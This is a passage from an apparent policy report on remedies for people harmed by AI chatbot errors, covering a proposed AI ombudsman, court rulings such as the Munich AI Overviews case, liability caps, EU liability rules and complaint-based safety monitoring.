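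A serious weakness of the system is that the bodies cannot impose binding decisions. A platform has to take part in good faith but may ignore the result. It might restore a deleted post to avoid an argument, even if it disagrees with the ruling, but it would have more reason to resist an order to pay £5,000. An AI ombudsman that awards compensation would therefore need binding powers like those of the financial and telecom schemes.

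Letting users choose the dispute body also reverses the problem with the UK's telecom schemes, because a body that often finds for users will attract more cases and therefore more fees. This does limited damage because the platform can refuse to comply, but it would be risky if the decisions were binding.

Appeals Centre Europe has also dealt with missing evidence, which would be a common problem in AI complaints. When a platform has not provided the disputed content, the centre has ruled for the user by default. An AI ombudsman could apply a similar rule to chat logs. If a company still had the conversation when it received the complaint but failed to produce it, the ombudsman could accept the user's transcript unless there was good reason to doubt it. The company would have to be allowed to explain that it had deleted the log before the complaint, as its privacy policy required.

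### Whether an AI ombudsman could work

British telecom providers must join an approved ombudsman scheme even though they don't hold individual licences. Since 2003, nearly anyone has been able to offer a phone or broadband service as long as they follow general conditions, which include membership of a scheme. Parliament could place the same duty on AI services above a certain number of UK users and fine companies that refuse. This would address the common objection that nobody can make AI companies join because, unlike banks, they have no licence to lose if they ignore an ombudsman.

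Voluntary membership would be quicker to arrange and might be worth trying, since an AI company could use it to reassure business customers. But the companies with the worst complaint handling would have the least reason to join, and they could leave after losing an expensive case.

The number of complaints is a harder problem. Suppose 20 million people in the UK use general-purpose chatbots and each complaint costs as much to handle as one at the Financial Ombudsman Service.

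| Share of users who bring a case each year | Cases | Annual cost | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | £23.5 million | £1.18 |
| 1 in 480, the rate for Australian telecoms | About 41,700 | £49 million | £2.45 |
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 | £235 million | £11.75 |

In the last row, the new body would be nearly as busy as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which employed an average of 2,491 staff and used 642 contractors in 2025/26. The true rate could be lower than any in the table, because most wrong answers cause no loss and many people never discover them. It could be higher if claims firms or AI agents started looking for cases. A service with paying subscribers could easily afford £1.18 per user, but at £11.75 a company might restrict free accounts or stop its chatbot from answering questions about money and health.

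An AI ombudsman could control its workload without turning away serious cases. It could require people to complain to the company first and to describe an actual loss, as the FCA's definition of a complaint does. If one false answer misled 5,000 people, it could decide one case and apply the result to the rest. The other 4,999 would then only need to show what they had lost. It could also send complaints back to the company for ten working days, as in Australia.

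Investigating a loss like Moffatt's $650.88 would cost much more than the loss itself, judging by the Financial Ombudsman Service's average cost per case. An ombudsman for AI could still be worthwhile, because most of its effect would come from cases that never reach it. A company that knows it will pay a £650 fee to defend a £400 claim has a reason to read complaints properly. But the fee should rise with each stage of a case. Otherwise, companies will learn to pay every small claim without checking it, and people who notice will make claims up.

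Critics could also doubt that one body can judge questions about tax, medicine, travel and people's reputations. In many cases, the ombudsman would need little knowledge of how AI works. To decide the savings customer's case, it would need the chat log, the account terms and some evidence of what she would have done with the right answer. She should get her £400 back whatever caused the model's mistake, though understanding the cause matters for preventing the next one.

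Medical advice is much harder. Even if a chatbot gave someone dangerously wrong information about a medicine, an expert might have to work out whether it caused the injury or the illness would have got worse anyway. The compensation claimed can also be large. An AI ombudsman should probably leave serious injuries to the courts and concentrate on financial losses, corrections and smaller awards for distress. It could still order a company to correct a false statement about someone while a defamation case went ahead.

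A British ombudsman cannot easily collect money from a company with no office or assets in the country. Most of the biggest AI companies are American, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have UK offices and customers, so the problem is greater with small developers abroad. The EU addresses it by requiring foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in a member state. A similar British rule would cover most users, because most people use a few large services, but anyone harmed by an obscure app would probably still have no help.

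The burden on small deployers is a better reason for caution. A bakery should not have to pay a levy and a £650 fee because its website chatbot promised someone a free cake. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges no fee for a firm's first three cases, and the EU exempts small platforms from its dispute bodies. An AI scheme could make similar allowances for small businesses, whose customers could still use the small claims court. It could also let a small deployer pass a complaint to the developer when the fault clearly lay in the model, although the customer should not have to wait while the two companies argue about it.

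An AI ombudsman should also accept complaints from anyone about whom a system makes a false statement or decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service generally helps only customers and a few other groups, and an AI scheme with the same rule would have turned away someone like Brian Hood.

Extending the existing schemes is the better first step, because they already have trained staff, binding powers and a way to collect fees. The case is strongest in finance, where the ombudsman service exists, losses are usually measurable and a quarter of people already trust general-purpose chatbots for advice. The government could begin with AI services that have more than, say, a million UK users, and count the complaints before deciding whether to create a separate body for everything else. This would not help Hood and others harmed by false statements, so the government should not treat it as a complete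 solution.

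## Courts, disclaimers and statutory rights

No ombudsman can order OpenAI or Google to compensate someone for a chatbot's false answer, so people whose complaints to the company fail may have to sue. Courts have mostly applied old rules about careless statements, defamation and dangerous products. Newer statutes fill some of the gaps, but they help people with physical injuries more than people who have lost money.

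### What a claimant has to prove

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which suits a customer who asks a company about its own rules but is harder to use against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. The claimant has to show a duty of care, and courts have traditionally found one when an adviser knew who would rely on the answer and for what purpose. An airline expects passengers to act on its fare rules. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about pensions, but it can argue that it never undertook to advise any of them. It can also argue that relying on the answer was unreasonable because it warns against doing so in its terms.

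The claimant must also prove carelessness. Every language model makes some false statements, so a single error is weak evidence of carelessness. The claim is stronger if the company ignored earlier complaints or skipped an inexpensive check that would have caught the mistake. But most of that evidence is in the company's files, which claimants usually don't see until a lawsuit is well under way.

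In a defamation case, the claimant must show that a false statement about them reached someone else and harmed their reputation. American law also requires fault. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. James Keene must meet this standard against Google. The law does not recognise a language model as having a state of mind, and normally no employee has read the answer before the user does. A company could therefore defeat many claims because none of its employees had seen the statement. Employees who have read a complaint about the statement can no longer claim they were unaware of the problem.

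In product liability, the claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused an injury, but usually not that anyone was careless. With chatbots, the difficulty is deciding whether a false answer is a defect in a product or just bad information.

### The Munich ruling against Google

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", followed by claims that the shop was known for dubious business practices and was linked to companies that trick people into paid subscriptions. It also contained a list of features of the supposed scam and advice on what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar text.

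The publisher and its subsidiary, GeraMond, had nothing to do with those companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Germany's publishing trade association confirmed this in an affidavit. Both summaries cited a law firm's article as their first source, but the article mentioned neither publisher.

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal warning, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

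The publishers applied for a preliminary injunction, an urgent order that applies until a full trial. The Munich Regional Court I granted most of it on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. The main question in the judgment, LG München I (2026), was whose statements the summaries were.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine normally has to act on a linked page only after someone reports an obvious violation, because checking every page would make search engines unworkable. The Munich judges decided that this rule did not apply to AI Overviews, because the summaries used their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. People could navigate the internet without AI summaries, so the argument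 that search engines are indispensable did not help Google.

The judges were also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had not made the false claims, and Google would have been responsible only if the claims were obviously unlawful.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if readers could discover the truth by reading on. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source. Few people seem to check the sources. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that people clicked a link in the AI summary in about 1% of visits to search pages that had one.

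The court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. The publishers had complained twice, and Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter most to search companies, because the court did not limit the duty to obvious violations.

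By the time of the judgment, the disputed text had disappeared, and newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of recurrence because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither summary contained.

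Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, but the money would go to the state, and the publishers received no damages. In Germany, a person can get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault, but compensation requires a separate claim and proof of at least carelessness.

Google had one month to appeal, and Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that it would. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google described the mistakes as "specific and narrow errors". Despite its headline, the article describes only a plan to appeal, and TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that it is not known whether Google filed an appeal.

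### Other German rulings

Sixteen days before the Munich judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The clinic's chatbot had told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the other titles the bot gave them do not exist.

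Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no false information about the doctors' qualifications. The court replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on its answers. After a consumer association complained, the clinic had added an instruction and a filter that stopped the false claims, and the court treated this as proof of control. That reasoning is sound, but courts should not treat every repair as an admission of carelessness, or companies may hesitate to make them. US federal courts generally don't allow repairs as evidence of negligence, but can allow them as evidence of control when the defendant disputes it.

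DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm ruling with Moffatt's case, in which the tribunal also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Two German courts had earlier taken a similar view. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that a Hamburg court protected personality rights against a chatbot's fabrication, and that a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews. The Frankfurt claimants lost because the court did not consider the summary false when read in full.

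A Berlin court disagreed with the Munich ruling four days later, although Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, partly because it thought users understand such answers as summaries of other websites. Grünecker considers this view closer to how AI search works. Both rulings could stand because they involve different laws, but they conflict on how ordinary users understand AI answers. The Munich court has the better argument when an answer contains claims that appear on none of the pages it cites, because those claims can't be a summary of those pages.

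### Defamation suits in North America

On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of child rape and other crimes. He is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who saw or believed the statements, and had not shown actual malice. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the decision is not a finding that Google defamed him. Judge Meghan Adams wrote that the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that the early stages depended on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

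One of Starbuck's theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own statements. The judge thought it too early to rule out that an AI system could understand its own programming. Letting Starbuck look for evidence was reasonable, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak proof, because the chatbot could have invented Google's motive just as it can invent a crime.

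The Munich publishers could get an order without proving what anyone at Google knew. Starbuck will probably have to prove this because he is a public figure. A private claimant such as Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have an easier task. PPC Land reports that the company sued Google in March 2025 after Google's AI invented a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Businesses can also often point to lost customers or contracts, as can some individuals. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, had a concert cancelled because an AI Overview falsely tied him to criminal offences. He sued Google in Ontario in 2026, and there is no record of a judgment yet.

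In another suit, Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. A settlement may give one person a better result than a trial, but other victims cannot rely on it as a precedent, and the public may never learn why the error happened.

### Suits over medical advice

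Courts have long protected publishers of wrong information, which poses a different problem for people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A US appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

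The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can ask about symptoms and give one person an answer that nobody else receives. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. On that distinction, a claimant would do better to argue that the chatbot lacked a safeguard than that it said something false. For example, they could argue that it should have recognised a dangerous combination of medicines and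 told the user to call a doctor.

The claimant still has to prove that the advice caused the injury. Someone with chest pain may ask a chatbot, be told that it is probably indigestion and wait a day before going to hospital. Their lawyer would need a record of the conversation, evidence that the client would otherwise have gone sooner, and a doctor's opinion on whether earlier treatment would have helped. Such cases are expensive, so lawyers are likely to take only those involving severe injuries.

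### What a disclaimer can do

According to TCI Law, AI Overviews end with the warning "AI responses may include mistakes" in grey text smaller than the main text. Answers on legal and medical topics also suggest consulting a professional. It is unclear whether the summaries in the Munich case carried the warning about mistakes. The court found that they contained no sign that they might be unreliable. TCI Law suggests putting a prominent warning at the top, but doubts that the current one would change the result.

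A disclaimer helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which a Georgia court decided before trial. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT had generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits, soon established that the claim was untrue, and never published it. The court also found too little evidence of fault and no actual loss to Walters.

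The two cases can be reconciled because the Georgia court knew what the only reader had believed, while the Munich court had to consider an unknown number of readers, many of whom would only glance at a summary. A disclaimer should count for more when there is evidence that the reader took it seriously.

A general warning that appears under every answer does not help anyone tell the wrong answers from the right ones. A note that no source supports a particular claim would be much more informative, although a company that can detect an unsupported accusation should usually remove the accusation. A warning to users also does nothing to compensate the person the AI accuses.

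### Liability caps and arbitration

The companies' terms of service also limit what users can recover. The table shows the main limits in the US consumer terms in force in 2025. Companies revise their terms often, so a claimant should save the version they accepted.

| Company | Most a user can recover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the past 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court is also possible |
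| Anthropic | $100 or the past 6 months' payments, whichever is greater | Courts in California |
| Google | $200 or the past 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | Courts in California |

A ChatGPT subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer about tax cost them $5,000. Someone with a free account would be limited to $100.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge, and the contract usually bans class actions as well. US federal law strongly supports these clauses, even in consumer contracts. Arbitration can be quicker than court, but the hearings are private and create no precedent. The company often pays most of the fees, so thousands of users can put it under pressure by filing at once. The UK financial ombudsman's case fee puts similar pressure on companies.

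Consumer law limits the terms a company can enforce. In California, a company cannot exempt itself from liability for fraud or deliberate injury. Under EU law, a term may be unfair if it excludes liability for death or injury, inappropriately limits a consumer's rights when the company fails to perform, or blocks access to the courts. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. Companies therefore usually write separate terms for Europe.

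Some caps can still be valid under these rules. A court may accept that a free service should carry less risk than a paid one, and it will probably enforce a cap more readily against a business than against a consumer. But terms generally bind only people who accepted them. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, did not give up any rights against OpenAI when someone else asked ChatGPT about him.

### The new EU product liability rules

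The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or cap this liability.

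The directive covers only certain losses:

| Harm from an AI system | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Illness after following wrong advice about a medicine | Yes, if the court finds a defect that caused it |
| Medically recognised depression after a false accusation | Possible |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, for the cost of lost data |
| An AI agent deletes a company's business records | No |
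| A missed refund because of a chatbot's wrong deadline | No |
| Damage to reputation alone | No |

Moffatt's loss would fall outside the directive because it was purely financial. Even the first row is uncertain, since the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. A developer could cite the horseradish case and argue that only the system's answer was wrong. The claimant could reply that an AI system which gives dangerous advice is defective. Courts will have to decide, and if they read the exception for information broadly, the directive will be almost useless against chatbots.

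A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault, including some for financial loss. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output, though claimants would still have had to show the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with financial losses must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law.

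### Rights to complain and to an explanation

The EU's AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority can investigate the company, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to compensation. The Munich court noted that the right to complain does not replace other remedies.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them, for example about a job, a loan or benefits. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover an ordinary false answer from a chatbot.

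Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules for these uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, so people probably cannot make much use of it before then.

They already have a similar right under the GDPR if a decision was fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had given her a poor credit score. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Such an explanation can reveal the mistake someone needs to prove to get compensation.

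### California's ban on blaming the AI

California passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument Aesthetify made in Hamm, and one close to the argument the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

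The law does not make companies automatically liable. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they could not have foreseen the harm, that they did not cause it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A deployer could, for example, point to a fault in the developer's model. Because courts had already shown little sympathy for the autonomy defence, the law may change few outcomes. Its main benefit is that claimants don't have to spend money arguing against that defence.

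### Whether liability makes AI too cautious

TCI Law warns that Google could protect itself by programming its AI never to say anything negative about companies or people. The AI would then not help users with questions such as whether a suspicious email is a scam. Grünecker also expects broad liability to encourage excessive moderation.

Making a search company pay for all the harm its AI summaries cause could lead it to remove warnings that do more good than harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI summaries warn users about 1,000 companies, and 950 of the warnings are correct. Each correct warning saves users €50, and each false one costs the company concerned €500. The warnings save €47,500 and cause €25,000 of harm, so they benefit society overall. But if the search company earns €5 from each summary and has to pay for all the harm, it earns €5,000 and owes €25,000, so it would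 do better to remove every warning.

Suppose that comparing the summaries with their sources removes 45 of the 50 false warnings, but also 50 correct ones. The search company then earns €4,525 from the remaining 905 warnings and owes €2,500. If the check costs less than €2,025, the company still profits from keeping the warnings, and users still save €45,000.

Companies could therefore become too cautious, but the risk depends on how well they can check their systems' claims and how much they must pay. Courts can reduce it by treating correction and compensation separately. A person should be able to get a false statement stopped without proving the company was at fault, since this costs the company little and doesn't restrict true statements. Damages can depend on whether the company took reasonable care, including after a complaint. In the Munich case, Google could have avoided most of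 the dispute by checking its summary against the article it cited.

### Small losses and slow courts

The Munich publishers got their order 115 days after their first complaint to Google, which is fast for a court, but they had to pay lawyers and received no compensation. Starbuck needed nine months just to get past Google's first attempt to end his case. Few people would go through this to recover a lost refund of a few hundred dollars, especially in the United States, where even winners usually pay their own lawyers.

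Small claims courts are cheaper and suit cases like Moffatt's, in which a screenshot and two receipts prove most of the claim. They are less suitable for someone who needs a developer's internal records or has to sue a company abroad.

Group actions can help with errors that affect many people. In the Hamm case, a consumer association sued the clinic, so no patient had to prove a loss or risk paying legal costs. Thirteen months after the chatbot gave its answers, the association won an order against the false claims and €260 towards the cost of its warning letter. EU countries must let approved organisations seek compensation for groups of consumers. But these organisations have limited budgets and will choose cases with many victims, so someone who receives a unique false answer may have to act alone.

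Courts are necessary even if most victims never use them, because a single judgment can settle a question that affects thousands of complaints, such as whether a company is responsible for what its AI says. An ombudsman or a company's complaints team can then apply the answer to small losses without a new lawsuit for each.

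## Turning complaints into safety monitoring

A company that settles complaints one at a time can compensate a hundred people for the same mistake without noticing the pattern. If it records complaints consistently, it can see which errors are becoming more common and which system changes came just before the increase. Drug and vehicle regulators have used complaints this way for decades, with mixed results.

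### From complaint to fix

Staff first need a common record format. A record of a dangerous answer about a child's medicine might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The chatbot gave the adult dose for a six-year-old |
| Error type | Medicine: wrong dose |
| Harm suffered | None, because a pharmacist noticed |
| Harm possible | Severe |
| Sign of doubt in the answer | None |
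| Product and model version | Phone app, version 5.1 |
| Date and country | 3 March, Ireland |
| Evidence | Transcript |

The record has two entries for severity because a near miss can be as useful a warning as an injury. The error type should come from a fixed list. Otherwise one employee may write "wrong dose" and another "bad health advice" for the same kind of error, and a search for either term misses some cases. Two people can code the same sample of complaints separately to check that the categories are clear.

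The company then merges duplicates. It counts one person's complaints about the same error by chat, by email and to an ombudsman as one event, but counts the same wrong dose given to two people in separate conversations as two. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) faces this problem in EudraVigilance, its database of suspected side effects. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database holds 31.3 million reports but only 17.9 million separate cases, because one case can have several follow-up reports.

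Each record also needs the model version, which is often missing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and their categories were incompatible. Developers said they need to know the version, the product through which the person used the model, and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several companies' models.

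Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting AI problems that requires six answers and has up to 30 fields, depending on the problem. It produces a machine-readable file that the person reporting can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Few ordinary customers know which model version they used, so a deployer should fill in that field from its logs.

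The company can then look for patterns, investigate them, change the system and tell the people who complained, a step that is easy to forget. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a financial ombudsman, investigates problems that affect many customers. AFCA's *Systemic issues* explains that the ombudsman cannot keep complainants informed about these investigations because they are confidential. An AI company could at least send complainants a short message once it has tested a fix.

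### Detecting a signal

In drug safety, a *signal* is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a side effect and that someone should investigate. One common way to find signals is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). It compares the share of reports about one product that concern a particular problem with the same share for all other products. The calculation works equally well for model versions. Take an AI company with 11,000 complaints:

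| | Wrong dose | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 (A) | 960 (B) | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 100 (C) | 9,900 (D) | 10,000 |

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)] = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

Wrong doses therefore make up four times as large a share of complaints about the new version. To judge whether this could be chance, the company can use the screening thresholds in EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft that EMA later replaced. One set of thresholds requires at least three cases, a PRR above 2 and a chi-squared value above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the version made no difference. With N as the total number of complaints, it is

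χ² = (AD − BC)² × N / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)] ≈ 65

Chance alone produces a value above 4 slightly less than one time in 20, and almost never produces 65.

The other set requires at least three cases and a 95% confidence interval that starts at 1 or higher. The interval depends on

s = √[1/A + 1/C − 1/(A + B) − 1/(C + D)] ≈ 0.184

Dividing and multiplying the PRR by e^(1.96s), which is about 1.43, gives an interval from 2.8 to 5.7. The wrong doses pass both tests.

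Small numbers of complaints are harder to judge. If the new version had drawn only 100 complaints, 3 of them about wrong doses, the PRR would be 3. But chi-squared would be 3.9 and the interval would start at 0.97, so the complaints would narrowly fail both tests. Since a wrong dose can kill, someone should read those three complaints anyway.

The thresholds are conventions. The review *Data Mining in Drug Safety* found published work using PRR thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2. A lower threshold catches more real problems but raises more false alarms. If a company screens 400 error types and none has changed, a test with a 2% false-alarm rate will raise about eight false alarms.

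### Why a high ratio proves no cause

The PRR compares complaints with other complaints, so it can rise even when the chatbot's answers have not changed. If 25 of the 40 wrong-dose complaints came from people who saw the same screenshot on social media, those 25 describe one event. Counting it once leaves 16 wrong-dose complaints out of 976, and the PRR falls to 1.6, which no longer counts as a signal.

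Or the company may have launched a health feature with the new version, which led more people to ask about medicines. If the new version answered 2 million questions about doses and the others answered 5 million, both drew 20 complaints per million answers, and the new version is no worse. Drug regulators often have only rough estimates of how many people took a medicine. An AI company can count its conversations and should calculate the complaint rate whenever its records allow.

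The ratio can also hide a problem. If a login fault brings 3,000 extra complaints about the new version, the share of complaints about wrong doses falls to 40 out of 4,000 and the PRR drops to 1, although the chatbot is as dangerous as before. A company can avoid this by analysing complaints about answers separately from complaints about accounts and billing.

Once a ratio looks suspicious, AI companies can test the cause far more easily than drug regulators can, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness with a different medicine. Investigators can put the same 500 dose questions to the old and new versions. If the old version gets 5 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and it cannot come from a change in what users ask. They can then change one part at a time, such as the instructions or the retrieved documents, until the errors stop.

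### Results in medicine, vehicles and finance

Drug regulators have the best record of turning reports into action. EudraVigilance received 1.77 million reports about medicines on the market in 2025. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals for medicines that the EU authorises centrally. That year, a European committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some about nationally authorised medicines, and 26 led to new information for patients and doctors. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* describes a study in which statistical screening could have revealed safety issues earlier in about 54% of the cases examined.

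*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential drug safety signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, mostly changes to drug labels. Among 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, the research supported the agency's action in only 17. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence or acted on weak evidence. Acting early can be reasonable when the action imposes little burden. A chatbot company could similarly add an automatic check to answers about drug doses before it knows the cause of reported errors, and remove the check if the reports prove false.

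Such a system need not cost much to run. The FDA's seven databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to operate, or about $6 per report. The FDA began replacing them with a single system on 11 March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*.

Collecting complaints achieves little if nobody has time to read them. Since 2014, General Motors has recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* links the switch to more than 110 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had identified the airbag failures as a potential safety issue but decided not to investigate.

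One NHTSA employee screened all 40,000 to 80,000 complaints a year and immediately discarded 90% of them, as Ranucci recounted in a blog post about the audit. That gives a full-time employee one and a half to three minutes per complaint. AI could now do much of the sorting, but staff would still need to check a sample of the rejected complaints. NHTSA also uses complaints to check whether existing recalls cover enough vehicles, and an AI company could similarly watch for new complaints after a fix.

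The CFPB, the US regulator that studied bank chatbots, sends complaints to the companies concerned and publishes many of them. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies reported providing non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 37% of the complaints sent to them in 2025. They also reported paying about $105 million.

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. The CFPB blames some of the growth on AI tools that act for consumers and on businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's credit scores, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Mortgages now account for less than 0.5% of complaints, so even if mortgage complaints doubled, they would still make up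 less than 1% of the total.

Companies can distort the record too. In 2025, they returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, more than 90% of them from one credit reporting company. The CFPB leaves such complaints out of its public database. That company may have received a huge number of fraudulent complaints, or it may have used the label too freely, so a regulator should check a random sample of the complaints it returned.

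The CFPB has responded partly by making it harder to complain. Among the objections published by Americans for Financial Reform is a warning from consumer groups that the changes will scare people away. The agency has also proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its size in early 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Marking suspected mass complaints and counting them separately would be better for monitoring, because discouraging everyone also removes genuine warnings.

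Ombudsmen can use one person's complaint to help others. Since 2018, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) has handled about 570,000 complaints, and its work on systemic problems has returned A$392 million to 5.4 million people, according to Broker News' *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow*. Even if every complainant received some of that money, roughly nine in ten recipients had not complained.

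Regulators do not intervene in most of this work. AFCA's *Annual Review* lists 225 systemic investigations that AFCA referred to firms in one year, and 9 possible serious breaches of the law that it reported to regulators. AFCA concentrates on putting things right for customers, while regulators can take enforcement action or restrict what a firm may do.

After one firm fixes a mistake, others may still make it. AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) describes failures in complaint handling and other problems that recur from one quarter to the next. Jacobson's *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights* summarises a later edition, in which AFCA warned about firms that treat the output of automated systems as final without enough human oversight.

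### People who never complain

Many people never discover that an AI system gave them a wrong answer. Complaints will therefore reveal errors with a visible result, such as a refused refund, more often than errors that lead to a worse decision unnoticed.

Doctors and drug companies can notice patterns that individual patients miss. Patients and consumers in Europe submitted only about 6% of the reports in 2025 to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug side effects. AI companies could similarly invite reports from pharmacists, tax advisers and others who see the wrong answers people bring them.

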